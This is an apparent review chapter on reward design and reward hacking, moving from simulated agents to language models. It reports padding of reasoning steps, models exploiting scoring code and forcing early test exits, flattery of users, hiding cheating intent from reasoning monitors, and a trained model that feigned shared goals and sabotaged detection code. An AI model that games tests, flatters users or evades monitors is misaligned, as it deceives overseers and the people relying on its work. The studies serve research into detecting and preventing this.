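### Why a reward for drinking led to more eating

If only eating earns a reward, drinking becomes attractive only after the agent has drunk, found the food, eaten, and passed the credit back step by step to the water. A penalty for thirst gives it feedback as soon as it drinks. The penalty also helps in all 12 environments, because the agent needs water regardless of where the water is. The reward function found by the search included this constant need, while the agent had to learn the locations itself. The agent ended up going back and forth between food and water.

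The size of the penalty matters because drinking has to be worth less than eating. One drink prevents thirst for 10 steps on average, which is worth about 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 before discounting. A meal is worth 0.51 more than a step of being hungry but not thirsty. An agent that drank forever would have a return of −0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = −1, which is better than the −5 of an agent that stayed hungry and thirsty, but only eating earns a positive reward.

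Suppose a designer had instead chosen 0.5 for each step without hunger, 0.4 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being both. The agent would then maximize its return by staying at the water, earning 40 but scoring zero, which would be reward hacking. Some candidates in the experiment had a milder form of this fault. They kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but it ate too little. The search rejected them because it counted meals rather than rewards.

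Researchers soon found faster ways to search. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used genetic programming and found slightly better rewards for the same task. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, calculated how small changes in the reward would change the score, and improved the reward step by step in minutes instead of hours. With their agent, which learned by a relative of Q-learning, the resulting reward came close to the best reward of 2009 but did slightly worse than a simple hand-written reward that ignored thirst and gave 1 for eating and −0.1 otherwise. How much a thirst penalty helps may therefore depend on the learning method.

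In a simpler world with one goal, Dabney and Barto also calculated the best possible return from each state and tried using these values directly as the reward. The agent did worse than with random negative rewards, apparently because it had found a loop of states with positive rewards and followed that instead of reaching the goal. When they used the same values as a potential, the agent learned quickly.

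### Empty boxes and hidden worms

In a second experiment, the food was inside two boxes. The agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life, so nothing it did in that time could raise its score.

The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 instead of −0.05 at the moment it opened a box. The agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, which would have looked like a waste of time to anyone who saw only that half, but it could collect food as soon as it appeared. With the best reward that depended only on eating, the agent had to learn to open boxes only after the food appeared.

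Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, added a third task. A simulated bird hunts for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor, where the bird can't see it until it arrives. The bird plans with a learned model of its world, but the model's predictions depend only on what the bird senses at the moment. So once the bird has found a worm in a particular place, the model predicts worms there even when the bird has just eaten the one that was there.

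The candidate rewards combined a reward for eating with a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in the same situation. The bonus was proportional to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. This value is 0.5 for an action last taken two steps ago and 0.9 for one last taken ten steps ago.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on the bonus | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
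|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Rewarding the bird only for what its designers wanted produced the worst result in the table, because the bird usually got stuck. The best reward put most of its weight on something the score did not count, and made the bird check the corridors systematically.

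### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

Sorg and colleagues argued that such rewards help because they compensate for something the agent can't do. They tested this in a version of the corridor world where the bird could see the worm. They varied how many steps ahead the bird planned, from 0 to 9, and searched for the best reward at each setting. From the worst position, the bird needed to look 8 steps ahead to foresee a meal.

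With a planning depth of 0, the bird ignored rewards and moved at random, so no reward could help. At intermediate depths, a bird too far from the worm to foresee a meal had no reason to prefer one move to another. The bonus for actions not taken recently kept it moving through the corridors until the worm came within range. In some cases this helped as much as planning two steps further ahead. At depths of 8 or more, no reward function did better than one that rewarded only eating.

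They conjectured in 2010 that this holds in general, and Sorg's dissertation gives the argument. If the best possible reward-maximizing program receives the designer's score as its reward, it already achieves the highest average score that any program could, so changing its reward can't improve the result. The best reward differs from the designer's goal because of the agent's limits, such as short planning, a poor model or too little time to learn.

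This is also why potential-based shaping isn't always enough. It preserves the best policy, but a limited agent may be unable to find or follow that policy. In one of Sorg and colleagues' worlds, the direct route to the worm led through a dark room where the bird could not tell two positions apart. When rewarded only for eating, the bird kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best reward penalized places where the bird's model predicted badly, so the bird took the long way around. In another world, a fan blew the bird back, and the bird's model could not represent how the wind depended on the worm's position. The table gives the number of worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

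| Reward | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird acts at random | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Eating only | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best found for the dark room | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| Best found for the fan | 89.6 | 80.6 |

The two rewards worked almost equally well when Sorg and colleagues swapped them between the two worlds. This is encouraging, but the bird was the same in both worlds, and in both it had to avoid a place it couldn't model.

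Removing an agent's limitation can help more than choosing a reward to compensate for it. In a longer test with hidden worms, the agent with the best reward ate about 75 worms per 1,000 steps. An agent that kept track of which corridors it had already checked ate about 115.

### The search still needs a correct score

Sorg's dissertation gives the example of a self-driving car whose designer rewards it for arriving and penalizes it for crashing. The car may then drive on the shoulder, because nothing in the reward discourages this. Sorg sets the problem aside and assumes that designers know what they want. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) likewise treats the designer's own score as known. The search therefore moves the problem of specifying the task from the reward function to the score without solving it.

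An error in the score could even do more damage here. If the hungry-thirsty score counted attempts to eat instead of meals, the search would favor reward functions that taught the agent to try to eat wherever it was, and the winning reward would look like a success by the designer's only measure. Because the search tries thousands of rewards, it has thousands of chances to find one that exploits such an error, much as evolution found the faults in Sims's simulator.

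Moving the problem still helps, because a score that only evaluates behaviour is easier to write than a reward the agent must also learn from. The score can be calculated at the end of the agent's life, using information the agent doesn't have. For Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle, it could be how often the bicycle reached the goal. A search would then have rejected their bonus if the bicycle kept riding in circles, provided that another candidate got it to the goal. The bootstrap problem can still arise. Dabney and Barto ran into it when an agent went its whole life without eating, and they made small random changes to the reward until an agent ate.

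The search also takes a long time. Testing each of the 3,240 hungry-thirsty rewards for a single life takes 243 million steps, and Singh and colleagues averaged over many lives and tried several settings of the learning program. At the Khepera robot's 300 milliseconds per action, even the single lives would take more than two years. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Lewis and Singh developed a method that improves the reward during the agent's life. Bratman and colleagues then counted the time used by the search as part of the agent's computing time. In several small worlds and the board game Othello, they found that an agent could do better by spending part of that time improving its reward than by spending all of it planning.

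### When the agent or its world changes

Dabney and Barto point out that a search over many environments makes sense only if the environments have something in common. A reward can also stop working when the agent changes. Sorg shows this with an agent that can eat worms, worth 0.04 points each, or use them as bait to catch fish worth 1 point each. Eating worms is easy to learn, but learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps.

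For lives of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the best reward function strongly rewarded worms and penalized fish, although a fish was worth 25 times as much to the designer. The agent could have learned to fish in that time, but would not have had long enough afterward to make up for the delay. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward function gave fish a high value and penalized worms. This change occurred at longer lifespans for agents that made more random moves, because they often ate the bait on the way to the fish. If a designer had used the best reward function for 25,000 steps in an agent that lived twice as long, the agent would have learned to avoid the better food.

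A helpful reward could also become harmful with a more capable agent. Sorg and colleagues' 2010 paper includes the acrobot, a standard test problem in which a two-part pendulum has to swing its tip above a line. The score counts the steps it takes to do this 50 times. On a scale where the tip's height h runs from −1 to 1 and the line is at 0.5, the best reward per step was about h − 0.1. It led to faster learning at almost every setting they tried. But the reward is positive whenever the tip is above 0.1, and reaching the line ends the run, so an agent skilled enough to hold the tip just below the line could collect rewards indefinitely without finishing. The paper doesn't report any agent doing this, and the reward may have been safe only because the agents could not balance that well.

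## The same failures in language models

The acrobot's loop was only a possibility, but in December 2016 OpenAI described an agent that found such a loop in a video game. Writers on AI safety still use the case as an example.

### The boat that never finished its race

In the game CoastRunners, boats race around a course. Players score points by hitting targets along the route, but the game doesn't directly reward progress. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) explains that the researchers had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Their agent instead found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a hit. It circled there, timing its laps to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

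Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle circled because of an added bonus, which a potential-based bonus could have replaced. For OpenAI's boat, the points were the entire reward, so adding a potential-based bonus would have left circling as the better policy. To stop the circling, OpenAI would have had to change what earned points.

OpenAI suggested imitating human players, adding human feedback, or learning from many similar games what a racing game usually rewards. It thought a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling. Knox and Stone had shown four years earlier that feedback can also cause circling, because people praise more than they punish. OpenAI's post refers readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* but mentions neither the bicycle nor Knox and Stone's experiments.

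The early failures fall into four types, according to what made the high score possible. The bicycle earned reward repeatedly by riding in a loop. GenProg's sorting program passed because of a flaw in a test. The cart that people trained by praise could earn more by circling because of its trainers' habits, and Sims's swimmers exploited a fault in their environment. All four types have since appeared in language models.

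*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains how reinforcement learning applies to language models. The state is the user's request plus the text written so far. Each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word, and the run ends when the model finishes its answer. Often the model receives a reward only at the end, for example for a correct answer to a math problem. Developers nearly always set the discount factor to 1, so a reward late in a long answer counts in full.

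### Padding answers with empty steps

A reward for the final answer alone is sparse, and a process reward model makes the reward denser by scoring each step of the reasoning. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added such scores to the reward for a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. The model began to write many short steps that contributed nothing.

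In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of a number sequence. It wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, then steps containing a single word or an emoji, some of which still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The whole answer had a return of 146.42, although no step could score more than 1.

In this training, a correct answer earned 5 points and each empty step earned 0.15, so 34 empty steps earned more than a correct answer. Without discounting, only the limit on the answer's length caps the total from empty steps. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, delaying the reward for a correct answer by one step would reduce that reward by 0.5 points and earn only 0.15. A model with a wrong answer would still gain from padding, but never more than 1.5 points.

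The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. The first column of figures is for the model's most likely answer, built token by token, and the second is for answers drawn at random from its predictions.

| Reward during training | Most likely answer | Random draws |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Check of the final answer | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Check plus a learned outcome score | 30.57% | 27.12% |
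| Check plus step scores, after one of five rounds | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Check plus step scores with the Clip repair | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Check plus step scores with the Delta repair | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Check plus step scores with both repairs | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Gao and colleagues first tried two common remedies, a penalty for each step and an average over all the steps, on solutions they had padded themselves. Both could still favor some kinds of padding. Their repair, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. Good steps then earn nothing and bad steps lose reward, so padding can't raise the total.

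The Delta repair pays each step the difference between its own score and the score of the next one. The second-to-last step gets its full score, and the last gets nothing from the process reward model. If c₁ to c₅ are the scores in a five-step answer, the total is

(c₁ − c₂) + (c₂ − c₃) + (c₃ − c₄) + c₄ = c₁

The terms cancel as they do in the 1999 proof of potential-based shaping, so a hundred extra steps add nothing to the total. The term that remains in the proof, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state, here the question, whereas the term that remains under Delta is c₁, the score of a step the model chose. Likewise, the return from any later step k onward is cₖ plus the reward for a correct answer. Delta therefore lacks the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

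Suppose one opening step scores 0.9 and leads to a correct answer 60% of the time, while another scores 0.3 and leads to a correct answer 70% of the time. With 5 points for a correct answer, the first step is worth 0.9 + 3.0 = 3.9 under Delta and the second is worth 0.3 + 3.5 = 3.8, so training favors the worse step. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a higher score can't outweigh a chance of success that is more than 20 percentage points lower.

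Delta in effect treats each score as a judgment of the latest step, as TAMER did with human feedback, and the only later reward it counts is the one for the final answer. With a true potential, step k would receive a reward of cₖ − cₖ₋₁. That would restore the guarantee, but then the process reward model could only speed up the language model's learning.

The repairs were better at preventing harm than at improving on the answer check. Together they added 0.86 percentage points for the small model, and on three models with about 7 billion parameters the differences were +0.40, −0.42 and +0.22 points. Gao and colleagues cite neither the bicycle study nor the 1999 theorem, although Delta relies on the same cancellation.

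### Rewarding the weakest step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blamed the practice of adding up step rewards. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model's average on five math benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. The process reward model gave high scores to general plans and low scores to faulty calculations, so the language model learned to state plans without carrying them out.

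Their remedy makes the value of an answer depend on its lowest-scoring step. They multiply each score by a weight that rises steeply as the score falls, and the usual training code then adds up the results. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5, almost all the weight falls on −0.5. Adding a step can't raise the lowest score, so padding an answer no longer increases its value.

A model can still increase its reward by leaving steps out. After about 270 updates, the model started to give answers such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The process reward model evaluates text from left to right, so it can't detect that no solution will follow and doesn't mark such an opening as wrong. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on step scores alone.

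*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result with a different process reward model that also used the lowest score. Within 100 updates, the language model earned the maximum reward with 0% accuracy by answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." With another process reward model, which used the score after the last step, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%.

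Low accuracy alone is weak evidence here, because the model was small and the competition problems were hard. Tiwari and colleagues therefore reworded the trained model's answers to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained model. So about 43% of the gain from training came from wording to which the process reward model happened to give higher scores.

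Correct answers are a more reliable signal. Cheng and colleagues supplied them for a tenth of the 8,000 training problems and used only step scores for the rest. This combination averaged 53.3% on the five benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for step scores alone and 48.3% for answer checks alone. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the combination scored 82.5% and answer checks alone scored 60.0%. On the other four, the combination averaged 46.0%, compared with 45.4% and 45.3% for the other two methods. The stability of the training is better evidence for the method than its final score.

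A run with doubled step rewards collapsed even with answer checks. Long, repetitive answers began to pass the check, and five updates later accuracy fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues tried giving no reward for answers that a repetition detector flagged, but the model learned to repeat itself in different words. In Ofria's work with Avida, organisms likewise found another way past the test after the first repair.

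Cheng and colleagues quote Minsky on the credit assignment problem but don't cite the bicycle example or the shaping theorem. Tiwari and colleagues don't cite any early work on reward design, or Gao's or Cheng's papers.

In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) suggest another cause of these failures: step scores may be noisy because developers have too few labeled steps to train on. They conclude that outcome rewards can work better in this kind of training. Better labels would reduce the reward for an emoji, but as long as training adds up the scores, any useless step with a positive score still increases the total reward.

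### More loops in 2026

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) shows why developers keep using rewards for partial progress. Before training, the model solved a competition problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training with a reward for only the correct answer raised this to 10.2%, while a reward that also counted five milestones raised it to 92.2%. The designers had to know the solution to write the milestones, much as Ng, Harada and Russell had to know the order of the flags.

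They report that models often try to "farm" such rewards by repeating early steps, but they don't give a frequency. Their reward function deducts 0.3 for going in circles without reaching the correct answer. Each milestone counted only once, so a repeated step should have earned nothing extra unless the model that judged the answers made a mistake. They also don't cite the bicycle experiment or the theorem.

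Loops can also appear in models that judge other models' work. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes one such model, which earned rewards when its criticisms matched those written by people. The model first wrote far too many criticisms, because a longer list covered more of the human one. After its designers changed the measure to count precision as well, the model learned with longer training to write the same criticism again and again. The designers then told the program that compared the criticisms to check for repeats.

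Capping the reward for longer reasoning can remove the incentive to pad it. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that earned 3 points for writing at least three lines of reasoning, whether or not the answer was correct. It wrote 6.13 lines on average, with more lines and more arithmetic in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. This is evidence that the model was not simply padding, and the likely reason is that a fourth line earned no extra points. Andre and Teller had limited the points for touching a soccer ball in the same way.

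In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had language models play a text-based boat race. The boat moves around a small grid and earns a reward for crossing certain squares in the right direction. A hidden score measures its progress around the course. After training, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters moved the boat back and forth over one square. Their visible reward was about 22 and their hidden score was near 0, while completing laps would have given a hidden score of about 50.

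Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, since the models settled on the first rewarding behavior they found. Their results suggest that the visible reward was also a cause, because it barely distinguished laps from going back and forth. A much larger model that completed laps without this training had a hidden score of 48.42 but a visible reward of only 24.07. Even a model that had tried both behaviors would therefore have had little reason to choose laps.

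In another of their games, small models learned to walk into water, which ended the run. Every step lost them a point, so they lost fewer points by ending the run early than by searching a long time for the goal. Selfridge, Sutton and Barto had seen a similar effect in pole balancing. Çağatan and Zhao cite Sutton and Barto's textbook and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but not the bicycle study or the theorem.

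### Coding models and their tests

A coding model rewarded for passing tests is in much the same position as GenProg. It can write a correct program, write one that works only for the tested inputs, or change the tests. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, counted such cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30.4%) on one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested the difference arose because o3 could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks.

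Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini designed a more direct measurement in *ImpossibleBench* (2025). They altered the tests for existing programming problems to contradict the written instructions. A model that followed the instructions would fail, so every pass meant that the model had put the tests ahead of the instructions. Kali had served a similar purpose for GenProg by measuring how many tests a tool could pass without doing the job. In one version of *ImpossibleBench*, based on repairs to real software, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. These tasks had no honest way to pass, so the figure doesn't measure how often GPT-5 does this in ordinary programming.

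GenProg made random changes and kept the ones that passed its tests. A language model can read a test, find its weakness and write code to exploit it on the first attempt. Hiding the scoring code should therefore help more against a language model than against GenProg, which never read the tests. Other fixes apply directly to language models, such as denying a program permission to change its answer files.

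A check can also be flawed when the model doesn't tamper with it. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can guess answers and keep one that fits the conditions of the problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that training may encourage this, because a guess can earn a reward and giving up can't, but notes that the idea still needs a controlled experiment. The sorting test that checked only the order of the numbers had a similar weakness, but it accepted wrong output. When a guessed answer is right, whether guessing counts as reward hacking depends on whether the designer wanted a derivation.

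In one of METR's examples, o3 had to make a piece of graphics-chip software run faster. The scoring program had already calculated the correct result, and o3 wrote code that found it in memory and returned it. The code also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish. The measured time then no longer showed how long the work took, just as faults in Sims's simulator meant that a swimmer's speed no longer showed how well it swam.

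Sims's creatures came upon the energy error through mutation, and selection could favor it only once it raised the score a little. In contrast, o3 could read the code and combine several changes that would have been useless on their own. Tests with reasonable inputs had failed to reveal Feldt's overflow, and they are an even weaker safeguard against a system that can search the testing program for mistakes.

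### Approval from users

Human ratings also shape the behavior of language models, and the people who give the ratings often aren't trying to train anything. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Çağatan and Zhao cite the episode as evidence that reward hacking persists in models trained on human preferences.

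In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model did well in automatic tests and in a trial with users. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

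The people in Thomaz and Breazeal's study were trying to teach a robot a task, but a ChatGPT user may press thumbs-up because an answer is useful or because it is pleasant, and the signal is the same. Knox and Stone's fixes for circling don't help here, because a flattering answer can earn its reward immediately.

The trial with users could not reliably reveal the problem because it depended on the same kind of approval as the reward. An independent test could have measured how often the model's answers to factual questions agreed with a wrong opinion the user had already stated.

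### Models that describe their own cheating

Lenat's group had to monitor EURISKO to find out why rule H59 had such a high worth. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they act, and some of this text describes the exploit. In the text version of the boat race, GPT-5-mini wrote that it had been moving back and forth, and then kept doing so.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a clearer case in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). During training on programming tasks, a model learned to end the program with exit code 0 before all the tests had run. The faulty libtiff tests in GenProg's evaluation had also treated exit code 0 as success. This time, the model's reasoning sometimes included an explicit plan to get around the tests. A second model given this reasoning detected 95% of the exploits, compared with 60%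 for one given only the actions.

Baker and colleagues then penalized the model when its reasoning revealed an exploit. According to Yang and colleagues, strong penalties led models to hide their intent behind harmless-looking reasoning. The exploit still earned its reward, so training removed the sign that the monitor looked for but left much of the cheating in place. Ofria's organisms had similarly evolved to stop replicating during the test, though they had no reasoning to hide. Monitoring a model's reasoning is therefore most useful when what the monitor finds doesn't affect the model's reward.

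### Cheating that spreads to other behavior

In the early cases, reward hacking affected only the task at hand. An agent that learned to ride a bicycle in circles had no other behavior to corrupt, and a GenProg patch changed only the program under repair. A language model uses the same parameters to write code, answer questions and operate tools, so training on one task can change its behavior in the others.

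MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They started with a model trained only to predict text and gave it knowledge of ways to cheat on programming tests, in one version through documents written for the purpose. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be cheated in these ways. One of the tricks was again to exit with code 0.

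The model learned to cheat on programming tests, as the researchers had expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave worse in unrelated tests, in ways nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to share its developers' aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

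Further training on human preferences in ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it continued to misbehave when it worked with tools. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks worked better. It still cheated, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%. The researchers suggest that a model that cheats against instructions learns to associate cheating with bad behavior in general, and that permission breaks this association.

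The experiment shows that the spread can happen with real training tasks, but not how often it happens in normal development. The researchers chose tasks with known weaknesses and made sure the model had information on how to exploit them. Preventing the cheating also prevented the spread, so repairing a faulty test can also prevent bad behavior outside that test.

A later paper, *Reinforcement Learning Amplifies Emergent Misalignment from Harmless Rewards* (Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026), examines whether cheating is necessary. Clay and colleagues cite it as an example of the surprising results of reinforcement learning in language models.

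Nothing in the early record is equivalent to giving a model permission to cheat. Randløv and Alstrøm could change the bicycle's reward, its physics or its learning program, but they could not tell the program that riding in circles was allowed. In the Anthropic experiment, adding one instruction changed what else the model learned from cheating, even though the reward and the cheating stayed the same.

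## Advice that was dropped, renamed or does not carry over

The repairs in the early literature add up to six pieces of practical advice. The table shows what became of each one.

| Advice | Robots and simulated agents | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Make progress rewards cancel around a loop | Largely dropped | In use again since 2024, sometimes without the conditions the proof requires |
| Keep the designer's goal separate from the agent's reward | Dropped in published driving rewards, in use under another name in automated reward design | In use for tasks with checkable answers |
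| Watch the behavior and not only the score | In use | In use, with other models doing much of the watching |
| Randomize whatever the learner should not rely on | In use as "domain randomization" | In occasional use, as a test after training |
| Write less of the solution into the score | Largely dropped | In use as "verifiable rewards" for math and code, unsuited to open-ended tasks |
| Expect each repair to open another hole | In use informally, through trial and error | In use as a warning |

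### Driving rewards that preferred a crash

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined the rewards in 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars, and studied ten of the papers in detail. Only one of the ten gave its full reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run, so the team got the missing details from the other nine papers' authors.

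At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded a way of driving as well as its results. For example, they rewarded staying near the center of the lane or steering straight, or penalized changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian. Eight of these 13 papers were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied in detail. None of the eight kept the added rewards separate from the goal, and none mentioned a guarantee like that of the 1999 shaping theorem.

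Knox and colleagues then compared the returns of two hypothetical trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Nine papers gave enough information for the comparison. In seven of them, the trip that crashed had the higher return, because the rewards for the first half of the trip outweighed the penalty for crashing.

A reward can pass this test and still accept far too many crashes. Suppose a completed trip is worth 10, staying parked is worth 0 and a crash is worth −50. Five completed trips then make up for one crash. If each trip is 10 kilometers long, driving beats staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 55 kilometers. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for the nine rewards. All nine would accept a car that crashed more often than their estimate for a drunk American driver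 aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would accept 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real accident rates are the wrong standard.)

Designers might object that a realistic crash penalty would teach an untrained car never to move. In the example, a limit of one crash per 100,000 kilometers would require a penalty of about −100,000. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the realistic penalty in the stated goal and training with a smaller one that grows as the car improves. Designers can do this only if they keep the goal separate from the training reward.

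"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" found no car that drove in circles like Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle. It suggests that designers had noticed such behavior and changed the reward, since all eight research teams that described their method had designed their rewards by trial and error. But a reward adjusted until one learning program behaves well may suit only that program.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other general method for validating driving rewards. It objected that these checks are hard to apply, because nobody can work out by hand every unwanted behavior that a reward might encourage in traffic. That is a fair objection to searching for loopholes by hand, but comparing the reward for crashing with the reward for staying parked takes only simple arithmetic.

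### Rewards tuned to one learning program

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) measured how well a reward transfers from one learning program to another. In its survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward. The experiments used a version of Singh, Lewis and Barto's hungry-thirsty task, in which four numbers define a reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent without hunger during training.

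They then changed the learning program and ranked the rewards again. The table gives the rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Change to the learning program | Rewards compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.99 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.99 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.25 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
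| A different algorithm (six pairs) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

One reward gave an agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents spent about 94,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when it was 0.99. Each ranking used averages of ten runs, so chance may have lowered the correlations, but the figures in this example come from 1,000 runs at each setting.

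Booth and colleagues also observed 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, working on the task for an hour. Each participant chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Every available algorithm could learn from a plain reward for not being hungry, but 97% of the participants added other rewards or penalties. Sutton and Barto advise against this, but Booth and colleagues point out that even they add an exploration bonus to one agent's reward in their textbook. For 53% of the participants, the best policy under their final reward did not do the task properly in every layout of the grid.

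The main cause was that participants rated each situation separately. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. The agent earns 0.3 on most steps there, while going for food risks −1 for every step it walks back thirsty. Overall, 83% of participants rated situations this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up, which a designer has to consider to notice a loop like this one.

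Booth and colleagues measured overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice when used with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one algorithm, a participant's earlier reward led to 138,092 steps without hunger and the final one to 1,031. Because the test replaced the participants' own algorithms and settings with standard ones, it shows that their final rewards transferred poorly, but those rewards may still have suited the original setup.

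Jakobi's advice to randomize whatever a controller should not rely on would help here too. Designers could vary the learning algorithm and its settings, and reject any reward that works with only one combination. Tiwari and colleagues did something similar with an already trained language model. They reworded its answers and saw the reward fall. Doing this during training would require a program that can reword millions of answers without changing their meaning.

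### Language models that write rewards

Language models now do some of the trial and error in reward design. In systems such as Eureka (2024), a language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, writes several reward functions, has a robot train with each, and revises the best one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. The best of the eight reward functions led to success in 89% of attempts, and the worst in none.

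The paper traces these systems back to Singh, Lewis and Barto and states the problem almost exactly as they did, with a "benchmark score" as the fitness function. So researchers in this line of work again keep the designer's goal separate from the agent's reward, but they have not returned to rewards that cancel around a loop. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that Eureka and a similar system, Text2Reward, lack the guarantee of the 1999 theorem. It cites Booth and colleagues as evidence that such rewards do change the best policy, although they tested rewards written by people. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that an agent given a bonus at every step can gain by delaying the end of the task, much as it could have with the acrobot's reward.

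*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also includes a small test of what the benchmark scores mean. Two of the researchers rated videos of simulated robots. On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of the 67 trained controllers reached at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple controllers by hand, one that hopped while facing backward and one that rocked in place. Both had comparable scores, so the fault lay in the benchmark rather than the learning program.

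A designer who only wants speed may not mind an odd gait, but a robot that rocks in place isn't walking. In another task, a simulated robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

Some of these systems also use a model instead of a person to judge images. One such model scored videos in which the camera angle hid the outcome. People noticed this and made new videos. Even people have trouble when the important quantity is hard to see. Their ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for arm movements, but only 0.26 for the humanoid.

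### Rewards for progress in reasoning

Rewards that cancel around a loop came back into use in training language models to reason, where adding up the scores for each step had led to padding. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the 1999 theorem and rewards each step according to how much it changes the chance of a correct answer. A step that leaves the chance unchanged at 40% earns nothing, however good it looks.

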